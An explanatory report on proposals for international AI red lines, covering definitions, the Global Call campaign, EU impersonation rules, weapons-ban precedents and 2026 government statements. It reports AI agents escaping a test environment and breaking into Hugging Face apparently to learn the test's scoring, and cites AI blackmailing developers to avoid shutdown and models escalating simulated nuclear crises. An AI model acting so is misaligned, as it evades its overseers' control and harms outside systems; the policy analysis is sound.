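# International AI red lines: meaning, proposals and what simulation exercises can show

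## What a red line for AI is

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that nobody may cross under any circumstances, with a consequence for anyone who does. Some red lines apply to people, such as a ban on letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others apply to the system itself, such as a ban on copying itself without permission. A red line becomes international when states agree on it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society campaign that began in September 2025, similarly defines the term as a prohibition on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

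Simulation exercises are one way to examine a red line before it takes effect. People play governments and companies in an invented crisis, and observers watch what they decide. It is an open question whether a government can learn from an exercise where a line should lie, or only how people and institutions behave once a line exists. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of limit, and people use "red line" for at least three kinds.

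### Three senses of the term

The campaign calls for a prohibition agreed between states. Governments would negotiate and ratify a text, and would then be obliged to one another to comply, as they are under the ban on chemical weapons.

AI companies and many researchers instead use the term for a level of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop work. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it in roughly this way, for thresholds that trigger a large response from developers or governments. The developer expects to reach such a threshold, which breaks no rule, and has written down beforehand what it will do.

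Strategists also use "red line" for a threat by one government to retaliate if another takes a certain step. The threatened government need not have agreed to the limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal of this type, in which rival powers deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure.

These differences have practical effects. A company that reaches its threshold has kept its word if it then adds the promised safeguards, but a state that makes nerve gas for its army has broken the chemical weapons ban however carefully it guards the gas. A threat doesn't depend on a promise, and it works only as long as the other side believes it. Public debate often mixes these senses. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, for example, presents companies' safety frameworks (their published policies on dangerous capabilities)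 as red lines already in operation, although the companies chose the thresholds in those policies and can rewrite them.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group of researchers that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, distinguishes use-based red lines, which restrain people, from behaviour-based red lines, which restrain the AI system whatever its user wants. The usual example of a use-based red line is a ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch, which applies to governments even if the software is able to give the order. For instance, a behaviour-based red line forbids an AI agent to spy on third parties through webcams, even when spying would help it with a legitimate request. The group expects governments to enforce bans on uses mainly by punishing violators afterwards. For bans on behaviours, it also wants systems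 to meet design requirements before release.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, whether or not the model has ever done it. For example, OpenAI's framework sets a "critical" threshold for hacking ability, above which the company halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The choice between these forms determines how early an inspector can step in, because a tester can examine a capability before release, but a regulator can punish a use only after it has happened. National rules mostly address uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the civilian AI rules of the European Union and nineteen countries that host no leading AI developer. It identifies 127 prohibitions in binding law, guidance and unpassed bills. Ninety address a use, 24 a capability and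 13 a harmful outcome, and none specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. The international debate concentrates on capabilities, so negotiators would find little national text to copy.

### The parts of a working red line

A workable red line must specify whom it binds, what it forbids, how to measure a breach, who checks for one, and what happens to violators. Most people would support the rule "AI must not seek power," but no inspector could apply it without these details.

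Most drafting effort goes into what the rule forbids. The World Economic Forum group wants a red line to be clear and measurable, to forbid something obviously unacceptable, and to apply in the same way everywhere. It concedes that several of its own examples fall short. For example, what counts as advising on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the person asking already knows. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that drafters fix one boundary where conduct is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. Developers must then prove that their systems stay on the acceptable side. The method suits self-copying, which involves identifiable actions, but is harder to apply to power-seeking, since a system that acquires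 extra computing power for a harmless task may or may not count.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* quotes one interview participant as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared risk. For example, a score on a standard test is easy to check but may have little to do with what people fear. Another participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which seems a fair description of this trade-off.

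Only about eight of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped identify an outside monitor, going by the study's percentages. Of the 127, 56 per cent name no means of detecting a breach, and most of the rest either leave the regulated party to monitor itself or do not specify a monitor. The share with no means of detection is highest among absolute bans, which most resemble an international red line. It is 27 of 39, largely because these bans are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

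### An example: "AI must not impersonate humans"

The World Economic Forum group and the Global Call both include impersonation among their examples, but the Forum group lists it as a behaviour and the Global Call as a use. The OECD-hosted essay lists it as both. The rule on use forbids people to direct a system to mimic a real person, as a fraudster does with a cloned voice, while the rule on behaviour forbids a system to pass itself off as human. These are different harms, so anyone drafting a rule has to choose between them. A chatbot with an invented name and no disclosure breaks only the rule on behaviour, and a clearly labelled clone of a politician's voice arguably breaks only the rule on use.

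The European Union has a rule against the second harm, Article 50(1) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to interpret it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but they give nearly all the details the slogan omits.

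The duty applies to the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. It applies wherever the provider is located. A shop that only installs another company's chatbot does not have this duty, but a firm that modifies the chatbot and sells it under its own brand does.

The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The duty covers systems that hold a two-way exchange directly with a person, including AI agents that send emails or make bookings, and an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts. It does not cover spam filters or human employees who use AI to help write replies. There are two exceptions. First, a provider may skip the notice where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that the exchange is artificial, which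 the European Commission interprets as cases where almost no doubt remains. This exception covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but not a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. Second, legally authorised systems for detecting and prosecuting crime, such as an AI undercover agent, may conceal that they are AI, although a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself.

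A provider is in breach if the person has not received clear notice that they are dealing with an AI by the time of the first interaction. It is not enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, add an invisible watermark, call the system just an "assistant", or state that the service "uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. An inspector could check for both by opening a session as an ordinary customer, looking for the notice, asking whether anyone human is there, and then repeating these steps by telephone. The exception for cases where it is obvious that the system is an AI would still require judgement, because what is obvious depends on the likely audience. A provider cannot rely on this exception if children or other vulnerable people may use the system and would find this less obvious.

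National market surveillance authorities do most of the checking. The EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model it runs on. Either can act on its own initiative or after a complaint from a member of the public. Violators face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two.

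California applied the same slogan differently. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human, and to notify users it knows to be minors in any case. The EU rule instead requires disclosure by default, except where it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. California also exempts customer-service bots and some stand-alone voice assistants, according to the National Law Review, while the European guidelines cover both. In China, a draft of December 2025 required providers of human-like AI services to tell users prominently that they were not talking to a person, China Daily reported. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

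Strictly speaking, the European rule is not a red line, because it makes an exception for the police. States that wanted an absolute version would have to abolish undercover AI agents or define impersonation to exclude them, and each government would presumably want a say over its own intelligence services. The penalties would need rethinking too. A fine works on a company, but a treaty must also provide some consequence for a government that lets its companies ignore the rule, and Article 50 offers no model for that.

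### Where the term came from

The campaign traces part of its case to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, which hundreds of experts and dozens of civil-society organisations supported. The guidelines' "termination principle", an early form of a red line, obliges those responsible for an AI system to shut it down if they can no longer ensure meaningful human control. Such control means that a person is really able to understand, decide on and stop what the system does.

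The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, then produced an explicit list. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing that March, sets out five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. No system should act to increase its own power unduly, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four lines.

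The entry on power forbids actions, while the entries on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid even the ability to do these things. A system would therefore violate the copying rule as soon as it could copy itself unaided, even if it never did. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed making states' access to global markets conditional on national rules that pass an international audit, a consequence that a domestic law cannot impose on states.

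Two months later, at the AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, and 16 AI developers signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The number of companies later rose to 20. Each promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That qualification moved the term from its first sense to its second, because the scientists in Beijing had wanted systems that could not do certain things, while the companies in Seoul promised to decide for themselves when a danger needed handling. The safety frameworks that followed added some procedures for applying the idea, but Jackson and colleagues find most of the thresholds too vague to enforce consistently. For example, "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon addresses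 a real worry but doesn't specify how much better people must do at the task with a model than without it.

### Earlier weapons bans

Advocates of AI red lines often answer doubts about feasibility by pointing to weapons that states have already outlawed. The bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines prohibit a danger outright, whereas most safety regulation is meant to keep danger at a tolerable level. Each ban supports the advocates' case in a different way. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, when the Cold War powers trusted each other very little. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 added an inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. A coalition of smaller states and campaigners secured the Mine Ban Treaty, also of 1997, without the largest military powers.

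The comparison is weaker when it comes to inspection. Inspectors can count and destroy gas shells and landmines, but an AI model is software with thousands of legitimate uses, and anyone can copy it once its developer releases its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found recurring objections: AI is intangible, it changes faster than institutions do, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has given governments a common view of the danger. Most of these objections also apply to the comparison with chemical weapons.

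Some of the researchers in that review think checking could still become manageable if inspectors concentrated on the advanced chips that large models need, because chips are physical and few companies make them. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them would not restrict model weights that are already public. The ban on biological weapons is probably the closest parallel, since the same laboratory work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. It is also the one with no inspectorate, which makes it a less encouraging precedent.

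The landmine precedent has another weakness. The mine ban treaty did some good without the great powers because each state that joined gave up its own mines. But developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable AI models, and a coalition without those two countries could not stop them from training a forbidden system. It could still ban uses on its own territory and set conditions for selling there, as the EU does with impersonation. A similar treaty therefore looks more plausible for use-based red lines than for limits on what models can do.

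### Terms for simulations

Because the historical evidence is mixed, some researchers use invented cases. A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or rivalry and see the consequences. A tabletop exercise is a short, discussion-based wargame or crisis rehearsal led by a facilitator.

Adjudication means deciding what the players' actions lead to, either by fixed rules or by a referee's judgement. It matters a great deal for red lines. If one team accuses another of secretly breaking a ban on self-copying AI, the game's designers or referees decide whether the inspectors find anything.

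A language-model player is an AI model, like those used in chatbots, that takes a role a person would otherwise play. It receives the scenario as text and replies with its decisions. Researchers can therefore run the same crisis hundreds of times, but a real cabinet might not make the same choices as the model.

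## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and how governments answered it

On 22 September 2025, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly in New York, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The campaign is run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, which works on AI policy. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two groups of governments have since issued joint statements on advanced AI, in September and November 2026, but neither statement contains an agreed prohibition.

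### What the campaign asked for

More than 200 people had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* by launch day. By 30 July 2026 it listed more than 90 organisations and over 300 individuals, including 11 former heads of state or ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Some signatories work for the companies that a red line would restrain, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, two Beijing research institutes and the AI developer Z.ai. Specialists in rival countries can evidently endorse the same text. But most of the politicians on the list are retired or sit in parliaments, so they cannot commit a government.

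On that page, the organisers give examples of possible red lines but endorse none of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together. This probably helped them attract signatories, since people who worry only about autonomous weapons and people who worry only about self-copying AI can both sign. It also means that nobody can count the 300 as supporters of any particular ban.

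The organisers want a treaty with three parts: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, appointed by the member states, to oversee compliance. Verification means checking that a party is keeping its commitment, using methods the other parties trust. National governments would write the treaty into domestic law, license advanced systems and punish violators. An international inspectorate could test systems from any company or country, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

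The end-of-2026 deadline could be met by only beginning work on a treaty. In their suggested next steps, the organisers describe two acceptable outcomes, either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a ministerial statement in which a group of willing states opens negotiations. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, so a finished AI treaty within fifteen months was never likely.

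### What the workshops can show

The campaign held six workshops in five countries over six months, starting in New York in October 2025 and continuing in London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. According to the organisers, the same six risks "surfaced independently" at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over AI systems, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and harm to children's safety. They take this as a sign that views on what is unacceptable are converging.

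The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes in detail a closed session held in London on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. The 76 participants came from 16 countries and included staff of national AI safety institutes, frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models), the OECD and UNESCO. In facilitated groups, they named risks that should never be permitted and discussed red lines to prevent them. They then considered whether each red line was politically feasible, whether a breach could be measured, and whether the terms were clear enough. Remarks could not be attributed to individual speakers. The Future Society's team transcribed, anonymised and analysed the discussions with the help of a software platform.

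The campaign's six domains are a selection from what participants in London raised. The resulting list has seven domains in the main text and eight in the annex, which separates children's safety from manipulation. The campaign's summary leaves out both AI control of critical infrastructure and the domain of human rights and justice. On infrastructure, participants discussed a rule that an advanced AI model may recommend an action on a power grid, water system or financial market but never carry it out without human intervention. They expected resistance from governments that fear the economic cost of adopting AI slowly. On justice, they discussed forbidding AI to decide criminal penalties or matters such as separating a child from its parents. They also discussed giving everyone a real way to challenge a decision that AI has influenced.

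The word "independently" is also hard to accept, because the session built explicitly on the Global Call, which had already drawn attention to many of the same dangers. The organisers' report describes the discussion groups as "curated", and when a campaign invites people interested in red lines and asks them to name some, they will give familiar answers. Agreeing on a heading is easy, too. In London, "loss of control" covered AI systems that deceive their developers, systems that improve themselves, and systems with access to large sums of money, so participants could all consider the heading important and still disagree about every rule under it.

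The organisers say the listed red lines had notable support but not full consensus. Some participants wanted strict bans to protect children, while others warned that broad restrictions would limit children's freedom of expression and their chance to learn to live with AI. On self-improvement, participants noted that AI systems already help build other AI systems, so any threshold would look arbitrary. Several wanted to pursue limits on autonomous weapons through existing UN talks, but others doubted those talks could succeed with so many non-democratic states involved.

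The organisers list representatives from the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark at the workshops, but none from the governments of the United States or China. The workshops are therefore much better evidence about the difficulties of drafting than about what states would accept. A harder test, which participants in London did not face, would instruct people to defend a particular country's interests and then present them with a rule that goes against those interests.

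Participants broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty was a mistake, and that small legal steps through existing coalitions had better prospects. This finding is more credible because it is inconvenient for the hosts.

### Delhi, Geneva and the American refusal

The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, turning the pledges that companies made in Seoul into shared thresholds. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, which called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no bans.

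The campaign's next opportunity was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states due to meet in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign wanted the Dialogue to consult scientists, companies and civil society and to set out clear, verifiable red lines in an outcome document. The Dialogue evidently did not settle the matter, because the UN human rights chief was still urging governments to agree on red lines two months later.

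The US government had rejected the whole approach two days after the campaign's launch. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that a good future with AI depends on independent nations and their leaders rather than on bureaucratic management, and he treated talk of existential risk as an ideological fixation that holds back progress. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, had already said that many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Kratsios repeated the refusal in Delhi.

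Most of these reasons are objections to an international authority, and fewer are objections to limits on AI themselves. The United States and China had already said in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI at a summit in 2026. A ban that two governments announce without setting up a secretariat would avoid much of what Kratsios objected to, but an independent oversight body, the campaign's third pillar, would not. The campaign's website lists Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's stated policy.

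### The Hugging Face incident and the statements of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The journalist Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that fifteen US state attorneys general demanded that the evidence be preserved. The incident gave advocates of red lines a real example of a break-in, involving a company with a published safety framework.

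Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, as Stanciuc recounts. He named no system, but the first example fits the July incident. He said that countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should, at a minimum, "come together around agreed red lines" (Citizen Digital, *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (Arete News, 2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification of AI safety and promised to write to the companies, urging them to take immediate steps of their own.

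Much drafting remains. Türk's examples of escape and blackmail suggest a red line based on behaviour, but "too powerful" suggests a capability threshold. The choice affects which models would cross the line, because a model that escapes during a test may be no more capable than one that does not.

Two weeks later, on 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement with other governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office hosts. Its 22 signatories that day represented 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China,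 France, Britain, Japan and India did not sign that day.

The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
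3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The statement partly addresses two of the campaign's three pillars, verification and an oversight body, but it omits the list of prohibitions. The statement's third request concerns capability thresholds that the signatories do not define, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. In this report's terms, that is an alarm rather than a red line. It could still be useful, because without an agreed procedure governments would have to invent one during an emergency.

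Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) had argued that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis, once the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The events of the summer give that idea modest support. The signatories referred to recent cases of AI systems evading testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, which is a fair description of what happened in July. But they asked the UN only to "explore" an institution. Either a crisis produces statements more readily than rules, or the July incident was too small to be the kind of crisis Chatham House had in mind.

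### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states, and omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Only the Dutch version includes verification among the areas that urgently need results.

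The Paris Call includes more commitments for companies than the September statement did, and some companies signed it. The signatory companies, governments and researchers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised to disclose known risks and set up mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

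The shutdown promise comes closest to a red line. Unlike the 2018 termination principle, however, it only requires developers to be able to shut a system down, and lets them decide when to do so.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, one of the two organisations behind the Global Call, said the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

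Little time remains before the campaign's deadline. The last event on the London participants' list of opportunities is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, hosted by the United States, which rejects global AI governance. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, after the deadline, as Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). António Guterres, who has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, is also stepping down after a decade as UN Secretary-General. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) regard the choice of his successor as critical.

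### Objection: vague wording wins signatures and settles nothing

The Delhi declaration is the best evidence for this objection. The United States and China both signed it, presumably because it required nothing specific of either. An article in War on the Rocks makes a related argument about military AI. It argues that the phrase "responsible AI" is so open to interpretation that it undermines consensus, and that rival powers often understand ideas such as responsibility, security and rights differently. Two governments can therefore sign the same text, interpret it differently, and discover this only when one accuses the other of a breach.

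Supporters can reply that some successful treaties began this way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the Global Call cites as a precedent, phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to cooperate on research but did not restrict any chemicals. A loose first agreement can bring together the experts and officials who later write a strict one. Participants in London had a similar sequence in mind, with red lines and basic commitments first and durable enforcement later.

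But the delegates in Vienna also agreed to keep working on a protocol and aimed to adopt it in 1987. Neither the September statement nor the Paris Call sets a date for a stricter text. For now, the objection seems right about both. It would be much weaker if the common evaluation framework promised in Paris included numbers, because governments would then have to argue over a specific level of risk.

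### Objection: a list of bans seems to permit the rest

If states ban six things, a developer accused of a seventh can argue that it isn't on the list. This argument has some basis in international law. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Lawyers often cite the judgment for the view that states may do whatever no rule forbids. The campaign's organisers may encourage this reading by describing red lines as the lowest common denominator among states and stressing that safe innovation can continue.

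The usual reply is that a ban adds to existing law rather than replacing it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, combines a short list of forbidden practices with duties for many systems that remain legal. An analysis in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, makes the same point about international law. The International Court of Justice has affirmed that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to all weapons, whatever their technology. An army that used AI to attack civilians would break the law even if no AI treaty prohibited it.

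Careful drafting can extend a treaty to some cases that it doesn't list. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so a new nerve agent is illegal before anyone adds it to a list. An AI treaty could likewise forbid a kind of outcome, but the rule would be less clear, because inspectors can identify a named chemical more easily than an intention. The Future Society also proposes using records of AI incidents to add new red lines, arguing that nobody can foresee every unacceptable result of a general-purpose technology.

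No wording can stop governments from losing interest once they have a treaty to show. This political version of the objection applies to almost any partial agreement.

### Objection: without the leading powers, it binds the wrong states

The weakness of the landmine precedent applies here too, since most of the countries that signed in September do not host a frontier AI company. Participants in London said that any universal red line on loss of control would first require those two countries to coordinate. They also feared that companies would withdraw their services from regions with strict rules, leaving people there without the benefits of AI but still exposed to some of its risks.

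Companies can sign even when their governments will not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, all American companies, accepted the Paris Call without the US government. However, their competitors Google and Meta did not, and a voluntary promise is hardest to keep when a rival has not made it. The signatory states also have little power over what an American company does in its American laboratories.

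Türk's inclusion of supply-chain countries suggests a stronger reply. Developers need advanced chips, and chipmakers need equipment that comes from a handful of countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on German optics. Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials. The Netherlands and Germany signed the September statement, and the Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris Call. These states could in principle refuse to supply anyone who will not accept inspection, but that would mean confronting the United States, their main ally, and neither text suggests doing so.

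Until the supplier states are willing to use their position, the objection is nearly decisive against limits on what developers may build, but not against bans on use.

### Legal routes short of a treaty

Because a treaty looks distant, some lawyers are working on other ways to bind states and companies. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology executives' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has helped try one method that needs no negotiation between governments. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which issued statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, such as those against health care or elections. More than 100 leaders in the field signed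 each statement. Koh explained that other groups working on such norms "were all stalemated" (Harvard Law School, *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*). The Oxford Process plans to take up AI next.

Such statements are not binding, but they can influence government lawyers and judges, who have to decide what an old rule means in a new case. The analysis in Just Security calls this "evolutionary interpretation", which is possible because most international rules are general enough to cover technologies their drafters never imagined. Several participants in London wanted to use it for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They would bring court cases to establish that the existing weapons treaties apply to AI, rather than negotiate a new and possibly weaker treaty. But international courts can generally hear a dispute between states only if those states have accepted their jurisdiction.

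On 6 October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first on AI and human rights, without a vote, as the Institute for Ethics in AI notes in *Towards a global AI human rights law?* Such resolutions are not legally binding, but lawyers can later cite them as evidence of what states accept.

National law offers a faster route to enforceable rules. Participants in London suggested that governments write red lines into the conditions for public contracts and financing, and that bodies such as UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, draft model laws for countries to adapt. They also discussed a market in licensed inspection, in which a government would set the acceptable level of risk and license private certifiers to check AI models against it. A company that failed the check could lose its permission to operate. The idea is modelled on product safety, where firms such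 as UL Solutions already certify goods. Licensed inspection would give red lines the inspectors and penalties that most existing prohibitions lack, although the certifiers would need protection from pressure by the companies they inspect.

These routes suit some red lines better than others. Existing treaties are most useful when AI helps someone do what they already forbid, such as making a nerve agent for use in war. No treaty forbids a computer program from copying itself, so a court would have nothing to interpret, and governments that wanted such a rule would have to write it themselves.

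## Banned uses: nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, surveillance and manipulation

Governments have come closest to agreement on red lines that restrict uses of AI. The United States and China have both said that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The 128 members of a UN convention are discussing weapons that choose their own targets, and EU law already prohibits some kinds of surveillance and manipulation. Governments tend to exempt themselves from these limits, which weakens all of them.

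### Nuclear launch

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account. China's account made the same point. This was a political statement, with no treaty, inspections or stated consequence for a breach.

The wording is also narrow, covering only the decision to launch. An AI system could still judge whether a radar signal was an incoming missile, select targets or draft the president's options. Militaries have more reason to want help with these tasks than with the launch order. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that a US strategy to speed up commanders' decisions with AI includes plans to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president who had ten minutes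 to decide and only the system's assessment to go on would still satisfy the 2024 statement. The quality of that advice matters, partly because language models have sometimes escalated in simulated nuclear crises.

In September 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made by "SI", and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest version of these remarks. In its account, China said only that the two countries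 should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is looser. An officer who clicks "confirm" is involved in a decision but may not control it, and neither government has said what counts as a major action. The 2024 sentence is still the firmer commitment because both sides published it.

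Either promise would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. They argue that AI has no equivalent measurement, and that methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect understanding of the software might not show whether humans are in control, since that also depends on staffing, procedures and the time available.

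### Autonomous weapons at the UN

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, a precedent for banning weapons before armies use them. But members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

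A group of government experts held thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He was speaking at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's task was to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. It adopted a report by consensus in September 2026.

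The report includes a working definition of an autonomous weapon. An earlier draft defines it as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's characteristics beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said for the record before the report's adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon if military personnel choose only a category of target, such as "tanks", and the system picks which ones to hit, but not if they have chosen the specific targets themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles.

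States reached this consensus partly by cutting language from the text. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of these weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to the laws of war rather than to all international law. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the changes to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed some of them at the last minute.

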